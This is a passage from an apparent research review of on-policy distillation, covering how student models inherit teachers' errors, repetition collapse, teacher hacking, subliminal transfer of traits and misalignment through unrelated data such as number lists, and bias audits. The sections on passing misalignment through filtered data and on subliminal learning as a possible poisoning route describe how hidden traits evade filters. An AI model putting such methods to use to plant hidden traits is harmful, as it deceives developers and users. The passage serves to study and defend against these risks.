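At λ = 1 this is ordinary reverse-KL OPD. Above 1, the student also gets credit for tokens that the teacher rates more likely than the original student did. If the teacher's advantage is a skill, this may strengthen the skill, but the formula exaggerates errors in the same way. For a choice between two tokens, with a teacher that errs 20% of the time, the student's error rate would settle at these levels:

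| Student's error rate before training | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.4 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 20% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 36% | 47% | 86% |
| 3% | 20% | 30% | 37% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 36% |

The students that rarely made the error have the highest targets, because they differed most from the teacher, but they are also the slowest to change. Setting λ = 1.4 had almost no effect on students that started without the error, except in one run of the smallest Qwen3.5 student, which ended up making it in 71% of its answers. The error rate of the Qwen3 student that started at 1.3% rose by 48 points, compared with 20 at λ = 1. For the student that had learned to stop early while unlearning its overruns, the rise was 95 points, compared with 9 at λ = 1, so it nearly always left out the last item.

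Li and colleagues also tried extrapolation on competition mathematics, without a planted error. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy from 37.3% to 32.1% when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, but raised it from 39.6% to 45.4% when the limit was 32,000. The same students took both tests. Extrapolation had made their answers longer, and 71% were cut off at the lower limit.

### Habits that arrive without a delay

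The same mathematics runs give the strongest reason to doubt that reverse KL protects against a teacher's ordinary habits. Li and colleagues listed phrases that the teacher used more than the student did. Of these, 1,248 never appeared in 1,024 answers from the untrained student. After 30 steps at λ = 1, the students had closed 97% of the gap to the teacher on the median phrase in this group. Phrases that were rarer at the start did not spread more slowly.

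This does not contradict the planted-error results, because the mathematics runs used about 57 times as much training and most of the phrases combined words the student already used. A phrase missing from 1,024 answers could still have a probability of nearly one in a thousand, whereas the planted error had a probability of about two in 100 million on some texts. But a real teacher's stock phrases are more like those in the mathematics runs than like a planted error such as a list that ends one item early, so a developer who chose reverse KL to keep out a teacher's verbal habits would probably be disappointed.

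### Tests that hide the error

Many developers test a model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. A student that has copied the teacher assigns about 20% probability to ending the list after the seventh item and 80% to continuing, so greedy decoding always continues. The test then shows no errors, but users who get sampled answers see a short list about one time in five.

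In Li and colleagues' experiments, 99.7% of the greedy answers from Qwen3's forward-KL students were valid, although about 13% of their sampled answers contained the planted error. For Llama and Olmo 3, greedy validity fell to between 89% and 94%, against a possible maximum of 95.3%, so greedy answers sometimes reveal the problem. Li and colleagues advise developers to report error rates on sampled answers alongside the greedy results.

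Developers also save several checkpoints during training and keep the one with the best score. The researchers examined 13 groups of checkpoints, each with at least one that worked well and at least one that was broken, meaning it produced valid lists less than half the time. In each group, they selected the checkpoint that ranked the items best, counting only the answers that software could read. This method picked a broken checkpoint in 8 of the 13 groups (62%), compared with 30% for a random choice.

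This happens because unreadable answers drop out of the average, so a broken checkpoint is scored only on the answers that remain, which in one run were just 2 of 212. Repairing answers before scoring them, a common practice, led to a broken checkpoint being picked about as often as chance. No broken checkpoint was picked when every unreadable answer counted as zero. The percentages are rough because there were only 13 groups (the interval around 62% runs from 32% to 86%), but counting unreadable answers as zero takes no extra work.

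Careful testing matters less if the student never acquires the error, and on this task a student could learn the skill without it. In a further test, the researchers started with a weaker student. Over 210 steps, reverse KL raised its ranking score from 0.60 to 0.69, and none of its 12,000 sampled answers contained the error. Forward KL also improved the student's ranking, but the student's score fell below its starting level when the researchers counted short lists as failures. Whether reverse KL also delays learning a rare good habit remains untested.

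### Grades that don't depend on the question

Real teachers have faults that nobody planted. In *When Teachers Mislead*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study grades that reflect a teacher's general habits more than the specific question. Suppose the retailer's student writes "We apologize for any inconvenience". If the teacher gives the last word nearly the same high grade whether or not it sees the customer's message, the grade mostly reflects how common the phrase is.

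To find such tokens, the researchers grade each answer twice, with and without the question, and measure how much each token's grade changes:

$$\text{gap} = \big|A(\text{with the question}) - A(\text{without the question})\big|$$

Here A is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probability of the token. Training then excludes tokens that have both a very small gap and a very large grade, positive or negative. Tokens with small grades stay in training because they barely affect the student.

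This filter raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 28.5% to 30.4%. It helped more with models that also read images, raising their average from 50.5 to 54.0 on tests of visual understanding and from 60.4 to 63.5 on tests of visual reasoning. This may be partly because the suspect grades persisted throughout training with images but largely disappeared early in training on mathematics.

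Both conditions contributed to the result. On one set of geometry problems, ordinary OPD scored 67.2 and ignoring the same number of tokens at random scored 67.6. Filtering only by large grades gave 69.8, filtering only by small gaps gave 69.0, and combining the two conditions gave 72.2.

The results are stronger evidence that the filter works than that the explanation for it is right. Jiang and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the tokens it removed on visual tasks were stock reasoning words. About 70% were content words, and most of these had appeared earlier in the same answer. Once an answer has mentioned a red kettle, the word "kettle" is likely to appear again, with or without the question, and a grade that reflects this isn't wrong. The filter may help mainly by ignoring grades on repeated words. Higher benchmark scores also don't show that the student picked up fewer of the teacher's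 habits.

### Grades that reward repetition

A teacher can also encourage behaviour that it almost never shows. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, to solve competition problems. The table compares the models' answers, which were limited to 8,192 tokens.

| Model | Correct | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
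|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after OPD | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have considered the training a modest success. The training curves also looked normal.

The problem was visible before training. Cui and colleagues had the teacher grade answers from the untrained student, then sorted them into ten groups by average grade. The answers in the top group were the longest and most repetitive, and almost none were correct. In another teacher-student pair, for which OPD raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, the highest-graded answers were shorter and more often correct.

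Repetitive text probably gets high grades because it is easy to predict. After a sentence has appeared ten times, both models assign a high probability to an eleventh copy. If the teacher gives the next token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.98, the grade is ln(0.99/0.98), or about +0.01. In a normal solution the two probabilities often differ more, and a token with 0.3 from the teacher and 0.5 from the student gets −0.51. The average grade is therefore close to zero in a loop and well below zero in a normal solution. Each grade also covers only the next token, so the token that starts a loop isn't penalized for the thousands of useless tokens that follow.

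A developer could have found the planted short lists by counting errors in the teacher's own answers, but that count would have shown nothing wrong with Qwen3-4B. To find the problem with that model, the developer would have had to grade a sample of the student's answers before training and read the ones with the highest grades.

Two changes reduced the problem without replacing the teacher. Excluding every answer that reached the length limit from training raised average accuracy on four tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed. Putting the student through SFT first meant it seldom produced loops for the teacher to reward, and average accuracy reached 16.4%. That student was also stronger to begin with, so avoiding the collapse doesn't explain the whole difference. Larger teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

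Cui and colleagues argue that OPD mostly makes a student do more of what it already does, whether good or bad. In two successful set-ups, the trained students solved far more problems than the untrained ones on the first attempt, but the difference disappeared when each model had 256 attempts at a problem. The researchers then checked the problems that only a trained student had solved. In every case they either found a correct solution from the untrained student or rejected the trained student's reasoning as invalid. Only the untrained student got extra attempts, so the check doesn't prove that the two can solve the same problems. But the result fits the finding that reverse KL readily spreads errors a student already makes.

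### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

During on-policy distillation (OPD), a developer can track the gap between student and teacher as it shrinks. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) ask when this measure becomes misleading. They define teacher hacking as a stage of training when the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the truth.

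Suppose the retailer's policy is to offer vouchers in 2% of complaints, the teacher offers them in 10%, and the student starts at 0.5%. As the student's rate rises to 2%, it gets closer to both the policy and the teacher's rate. From 2% to 10%, it keeps getting closer to the teacher's rate but moves away from the policy.

Nobody has a formula for the truth for language in general, so the researchers used a third model, the oracle, in its place. The oracle wrote answers to real prompts, the teacher learned from those answers, and the student learned from the teacher. Because the researchers had all three models, they could measure the student's distance from the teacher and also its distance from the oracle, which a developer normally can't measure.

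Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but not when the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the data. Ways to increase variety with less computation include using more varied prompts and generating a larger fixed set of answers before training.

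The experiments also showed a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. At first, the student's distance from the teacher fell as a power of the number of training steps, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Hacking began when the curve departed from that line.

*Correcting or Continuing?* reports a similar split between imitation and accuracy, using correct answers to competition problems in place of the oracle. Its student, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 904 problems that it often got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if they were independent. But most comparisons share a student and a test of only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score on that test varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this training failed to help than that it did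 harm.

Whether the data is fixed or fresh matters for OPD because grading new text at every step takes a lot of compute. In a version that uses less, the student writes its answers once, the teacher grades them once, and training reuses the stored grades. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that this reuse makes the quality of the grades more important.

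Fresh data does not stop every error, though. The forward-KL students in *ErrOPD* wrote new text at every step and still learned to end lists early, and so did the student that collapsed into repetition. Tiapkin and colleagues measured an average distance over whole answers, and an error at one position in 170 barely changes it. A student can get closer to the truth overall and still learn the error, so a developer has to count that error separately.

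## Experiments on traits hidden in unrelated data

A developer who suspects that a teacher model ends lists early can read its answers and count the short ones. This check fails if the answers contain no trace of the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained only on lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls could come to prefer owls too. They named this effect subliminal learning. The earlier experiments with selected preference pairs used ordinary English, which leaves more room for a subtle hint about owls than a list of three-digit numbers does.

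### The number experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers give a copy of a model some trait, either with a system prompt such as "You love owls" or by fine-tuning. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
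5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Nature published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, gave that answer 12% of the time, so the teacher's preference raised the rate by about 48 percentage points.

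A student trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, but the student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

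Cloud and colleagues searched the data for hidden references to the traits. AI classifiers proved unreliable, and the researchers found no signs of the traits when they read many examples themselves. They got stronger evidence that the numbers had no hidden meaning by changing the student model. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student, which should also have picked it up if the lists referred to it in a way any reader could understand. The preference did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Feng and colleagues see this kind of transfer as a possible route for deliberate poisoning because some of it survives data filtering.

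### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student toward the teacher.

A short derivation with a squared loss shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step with learning rate η then moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is the direction in which the teacher moved, multiply it by Δ:

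$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

J depends on the input, but a square is never negative, so training on either a list of numbers or a conversation about owls can't move the student away from the teacher. The movement toward the teacher may still be tiny, and the result covers only one training step.

In a toy example, a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its score for owls is a, and its score for the number 285 is a + b. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls sets a to 1, which also raises its score for 285 to 1. When the student trains to match the teacher's score for 285, both weights rise equally until they add up to 1. The student ends with a = 0.5, half the teacher's preference for owls, without training on any data about owls. A different model's score for 285 might depend on b and a third weight, c, in which case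 matching the teacher's score would leave a at 0.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because that teacher got its preference from a system prompt and so had the same weights as the student. To explain this case, Feng and colleagues cite a theory that the student learns an internal shift that imitates the prompt's effect.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

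### What the numbers carry

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* offers a more specific explanation, that some numbers and animals may be entangled inside a model, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a particular number, it became more likely to name the linked animal as its favourite. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins and failed for bulls, dogs and lions.

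Evidence from other traits is less favourable to this explanation. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students using teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours, and did the same for cities, animals and trees. They measured how much training with each teacher raised the probability of each of the 30 answers, then checked which properties of the teacher predicted the pattern. Across twelve settings, measures based on entangled tokens correlated with the pattern at between −0.13 and 0.44. A measure based on adding the internal effect of the teacher's prompt to an untrained model correlated more strongly, at 0.35 to 0.81.

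The frequency of each number can also carry much of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the first numbers in a biased teacher's lists and built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompt, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so where the signal lies seems to differ between models.

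### The dispute over LoRA

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on how the developer trains the student. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists per animal and varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
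|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

For each animal, the effect was strongest at a middle rank and weak or absent at the highest. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect at any rank.

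However, Nief and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.0002, for all their runs. Low ranks need higher rates in this set-up, so the weak results on the left of the table may only reflect a rate that was too low. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison and tuned the rate for each rank. The peak in the middle disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, against 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

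More data removed most of the remaining difference. With 500,000 different lists, models acquired a strong preference at every rank they tested, and also with full training. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng reports similar results for owls and dogs with up to a million lists. Adding different lists worked better than repeating the same ones. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

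The two-weight example suggests why restrictions and varied data can have the same effect. If training could change only a, the student would need a = 1 to match the number, and would acquire the whole preference. The same happens if both weights can change but the student must also match a second number whose score is a − b, because the only solution is then a = 1 and b = 0. Repeating the first number would not narrow the solutions in this way. If training could change only b, the student would acquire none of the preference. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' suggestion that complex traits may need higher ranks.

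Two other groups also found the effect outside low-rank LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 lists became about 48 times as likely to give the trait as an answer with rank-8 LoRA, and about 31 times as likely with rank-256 LoRA. With full training, students in the cat experiment also generated cats more often than the original model did. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model using full training and the simplest form of gradient descent.

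LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much easier to produce, but the effect is not an artifact of LoRA. Full training on 10,000 or 25,800 lists passed on little or nothing in either group's experiments. The results that made the effect famous came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

### Tests that miss the trait

A student can acquire a trait but not show it when tested with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, then tested them with that prompt and others. At rank 32, the wolf student named wolves 50% of the time with the same prompt, 13% with an empty one and 20% with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The 13% and 20% figures barely changed with rank, so they are probably close to the untrained model's rates.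 A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named wolves up to 98% of the time with that prompt and about 1% with Qwen's.

The researchers traced the effect to particular words. Switching the LoRA adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the preference, and switching it off only for that word removed most of the preference. The position of the text mattered less. For owls, the highest rate rose from 21% to 58% when the researchers moved the same text from the system prompt to the user's message. If the retailer trained its model with one standing instruction and tested it with another, it might wrongly conclude that the model had inherited nothing.

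Whether a test detects the trait also depends on the question and the sampling settings. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. In one fully trained student, the probability of "cat" rose from the start of training, but sampled answers showed almost no cats for the first thousand steps. The sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the preference did not appear in answers until it was quite strong.

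Researchers may also test for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, the trait that gained most was not the teacher's own. It was usually a related one, such as a colour of similar hue.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student need the same base model for traits to transfer. Their theorem shows that shared weights are enough for some transfer, but not that they are necessary, and a weak effect between unrelated models would be easy to miss in a few runs. Tang and colleagues did thousands of runs. Because their models had no chat training, they measured the probability each student assigned to the teacher's favorite animal after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". They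 compared each student with a control trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

The researchers varied the models' starting weights and the order in which the models had seen their training text. They had to train two of the models themselves, because published models labelled as having different starting weights turned out to have the same ones. The students in the table were trained with LoRA, so the results don't show how training all the weights would affect transfer between different models.

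| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain among those runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
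| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians make the two groups look more similar than they are, because Tang and colleagues calculated them only from students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. For the same Pythia model, 97% of runs met this condition, so the median of 35.3 points is close to the result of a typical run. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, only 19% met it, so the median of 0.8 points covers only roughly the best fifth of runs. A typical run in that group gave the animal no higher a probability than the highest control did.

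The selection suits the researchers' question of whether transfer between different models happens at all. If the biased teacher had made no difference, there would have been a 95% chance that at most about 586 runs with different weights and data order scored above every control, but 5,010 did. One of these students gained 61 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, training did little such damage, and same-model transfer was only about four times as strong as transfer between different models, by the same selective medians.

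The results were different with on-policy distillation (OPD). The student continued passages of ordinary text, a filter removed continuations that mentioned animals, and training used reverse KL over the teacher's full set of token probabilities. Every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not the two models shared starting weights, data order or training text. The effect was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs. In a wider test, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. These results therefore don't show that large teachers routinely influence small students in this way.

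Some of this transfer may not be subliminal. The filter hid mentions of animals in the text, but the teacher's probabilities still included one for "bear" at every position. In a related experiment with forward KL, Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from them. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and in a similar test from a small Pythia model to a larger one, it almost disappeared. Training on full probabilities exposes the student directly to the teacher's preferences, even when the text is about something else.

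### Misalignment under on-policy distillation

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OPD could also pass on harmful behaviour. Each teacher was an aligned model fine-tuned on harmful answers from one combination of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries about sport. The student started as a copy of the same aligned model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts.

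The researchers compared three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trained on the teacher's answers after a filter had removed any misaligned ones. In off-policy distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution on filtered answers, using forward KL. In on-policy distillation (OPD) with reverse KL, the student learned only from the teacher's scores for the tokens the student had chosen. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave answers that Gemini-2.5-Flash judged misaligned but coherent. The untrained student gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

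| Method | Trained on varied prompts | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| OPD, reverse KL | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation, forward KL | 71.5% | 31.8% |

OPD therefore passed on more misalignment than SFT did when the prompts were varied, but not when they were mathematical. The varied prompts covered 29 topics and asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same four tasks that the researchers used to make and test the teachers. This data was much more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are. The mathematics results are closer to subliminal learning in the original sense. Misalignment still rose by about 18 points with mathematics, although the student saw more than six times as many examples per pass as with the varied prompts.

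Askin and colleagues tested whether the student became misaligned because it sometimes wrote harmful answers during OPD and the teacher rewarded them. They removed misaligned answers before each training step, which discarded 15% to 20% of what the student wrote. After three passes, the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

They then separated the influence of the teacher from that of the text. One Qwen3-14B teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and another to write harmful summaries about sport. Each teacher graded both its own answers and the other's, using off-policy distillation. The table shows how often the students were misaligned on different kinds of request.

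| Teacher | Model that wrote the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

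The pattern changed far more with the teacher than with the model that wrote the answers, which barely affected it. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much of it transfers. This table is good evidence for the first claim, and the difference between varied prompts and mathematics supports the second. But the experiment used forward KL, so it doesn't show that either claim holds under OPD.

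A teacher can also make a student more aligned. When the researchers distilled an aligned teacher into misaligned students, all three methods brought the students close to the original model's level of alignment.

### Why reverse KL might pass on misalignment quickly

In the planted-error experiments, reverse KL passed on almost none of a rare error within 42 training steps, yet it passed on a great deal of misalignment here. Li and colleagues suggest that the two results are compatible if misalignment is passed on through decisions the student already makes often. Neither group's experiments test this hypothesis directly.

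Suppose that in 30% of cases the retailer's student tells customers a repair "will" work, and in the rest that it "may", while an overconfident teacher says "will" in 60%. Under the two-token formula, reverse KL moves the student's log-odds by 2η × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.25, or about 0.53η, each time the choice comes up. That is about 64 times the shift for the rare voucher error in the earlier example, and similar choices may occur several times in every reply. Because the same weights affect many decisions, hundreds of small shifts toward overconfidence could make dangerous advice more likely, even if the student had almost never given any. Li and colleagues showed that this can happen with lists, where correcting a common overrun taught students to stop too early.

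One of at least two other explanations is that reverse KL may have increased a behaviour the Llama student already had. Before training, 6.7% of the student's test answers were misaligned, far above the 0.1% to 0.3% at which reverse KL began to spread planted errors. The filtering experiment is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a filter that judges whole answers can let mildly harmful ones through.

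Shared weights could also explain the difference. Askin and colleagues used altered copies of the students as teachers, while Li and colleagues used larger models. When teacher and student are nearly identical, forward and reverse KL have almost the same shape, so the argument that any training step moves the student toward the teacher applies to both. Tang and colleagues found no consistent same-model advantage under OPD, which is evidence against this explanation, though only for preferences about animals, trees and colours in mostly small models.

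The most direct test of the hypothesis would adapt Li and colleagues' method of changing the gradient at chosen points. Researchers could repeat the misalignment experiment but shrink the gradient wherever the student often chooses either of two tokens and the teacher has a stronger preference for one. If these decisions carry the trait, most of the misalignment should disappear. Common decisions supply much of the gradient under reverse KL, so a control run would have to shrink the gradient elsewhere by the same total amount. Otherwise, the student might stay aligned only because it had learned less overall.

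Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could train the student until fewer than 0.05% of its answers were misaligned, then distil it from the same teacher. If misalignment still passed quickly, the student's starting rate of misalignment could not be the main reason. They could also plant the short-list error in a copy of the student and use that copy as the teacher. If reverse KL then passed on the error within 42 steps, shared weights would explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

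## Audits of finished students and the judges used in them

In most experiments so far, researchers planted a bias and then looked for it in the student. An auditor usually has a finished student, sometimes access to its teacher, and no list of what might have gone wrong. Giving both models the same tests can show that they share a fault, but without a control student it can't show that the fault came from the teacher.

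### Whether debiasing survives distillation

A model can learn to tell water birds from land birds by looking at the background, because most photographs of ducks include water. This spurious cue usually points to the right answer, but it misleads the model when a duck is standing in a field. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether a teacher that has learned to ignore such cues passes this ability to its student. They applied eight debiasing methods to two image and two text datasets. For each method, they trained a large model, distilled it into smaller ones, and trained small models without a teacher.

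Researchers measured accuracy on ordinary examples and on examples where a cue misleads, and called the difference the spurious gap. A model that correctly classifies 92% of ordinary photographs and 75% of misleading ones has a gap of 17 points.

The students did worse than their teachers on both kinds of example. On the text datasets, they were up to about 5 points less accurate when the cue was misleading. A larger teacher did not reliably help. In one comparison without debiasing, giving the smallest student a larger teacher widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

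Small models tend to be less robust than large ones anyway, so it is fairer to compare the distilled students with small models trained without a teacher. The students were more accurate than these models on ordinary examples and, on the text datasets, within about 1 point of them on misleading ones. This made their spurious gap wider, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation can increase a student's reliance on spurious cues. But the gap on the text datasets widened because the students improved on ordinary examples while staying about level on misleading ones. The results show clearly that much of the teacher's robustness failed to reach the student, and less clearly that the teacher made the student more biased.

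All the models came from the BERT, T5, ResNet and ViT families, which are older and mostly much smaller than current chat models. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting the student from the teacher's weights, distilling in several rounds and adding better training data.

### When the student is more biased than its teacher

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, deliberately biased a teacher on one task. The bias appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's.

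The 7.5-point difference between student and teacher is the amplification. Transmission would be 76.9 points if measured against a control student that never showed the bias. A student that showed the bias in 40% of its answers would have inherited a great deal of it without any amplification, and an auditor who checked only whether the student was worse than its teacher would miss this.

Under the two-token formulas, a student stops at its teacher's rate, so the formulas can't explain a student that goes further. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar overshoot when the bias was in the training data. They trained three base models on mixtures of two groups' answers, such as those of Democrats and Republicans, to survey questions on which the groups most often differ. On the questions the training covered, the models leaned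 further than the data did toward the group with the larger share of the answers. The overshoot also appeared in the models' full probabilities, so it didn't come from counting only the most likely answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their lean stayed close to that of the data.

### Political and religious leanings

Liu and colleagues then used some of these models as teachers. They measured a model's lean with an agreement score, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which it gives each group's majority answer:

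$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A model that gives the Democrats' answer to 120 questions, the Republicans' to 60 and some other answer to 20 scores 0.67. For each topic (party, education and religion), the researchers picked two teachers with opposite leanings. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary test sets: common-sense puzzles, general knowledge or school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned one student on each teacher's answers and subtracted one student's agreement score from the other's.

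The difference was in the teachers' direction for every topic, test set and student model. General-knowledge questions can touch on politics, so the mathematics results are stronger evidence that the leaning passed through unrelated answers. The teachers were all versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but students from the Qwen and OLMo families also picked up their leanings, with the weakest effect in Qwen. Number lists, by contrast, did not pass a preference from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5.

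The two teachers have opposite leanings, so each acts as a control for the other. How strongly a leaning transferred also depended on how the teacher had acquired it. Teachers trained with reinforcement learning after SFT passed on the most, and those trained with DPO after SFT passed on the least, although their own agreement scores were similar. Testing a teacher's opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how much of them the student will inherit.

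An audit of real students found much less. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, using 10,030 prompts designed to reveal political censorship. Very few of the students' answers were censored. In one case, a student avoided a sensitive question by saying it was DeepSeek-R1, its teacher.

The rate could be low because few of R1's training answers concerned politics, which would have given the students few refusals to copy, so it doesn't show that censorship is hard to inherit. The little censorship the students did show need not come from R1, since four of the six started from Qwen models, which may already have avoided some of these subjects. Running the same prompts on the original Qwen and Llama models would help to settle where it came from.

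### A stable average can hide inheritance

In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher's fault was that it often reached the length limit before giving a final answer. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images, gave a final answer to only 78% of a set of geometry problems. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter student on 900 problems, using either on-policy distillation (OPD) or SFT on the teacher's correct solutions. The table shows how often the students gave a final answer to 500 test problems.

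| Student | Problems the teacher finished (391) | Problems it did not finish (109) | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 35% | 65% |
| After SFT | 85% | 45% | 76% |
| After OPD | 75% | 20% | 63% |

After OPD, the student's finish rate fell by 15 points on the problems that the teacher left unfinished and rose slightly on the others, so its failures shifted toward the same problems as the teacher's. An auditor who looked only at the last column would miss this, because the student's overall finish rate barely changed. The problems the teacher left unfinished are probably harder, so some of the overlap would exist without inheritance, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why training lowered the rate there and not elsewhere.

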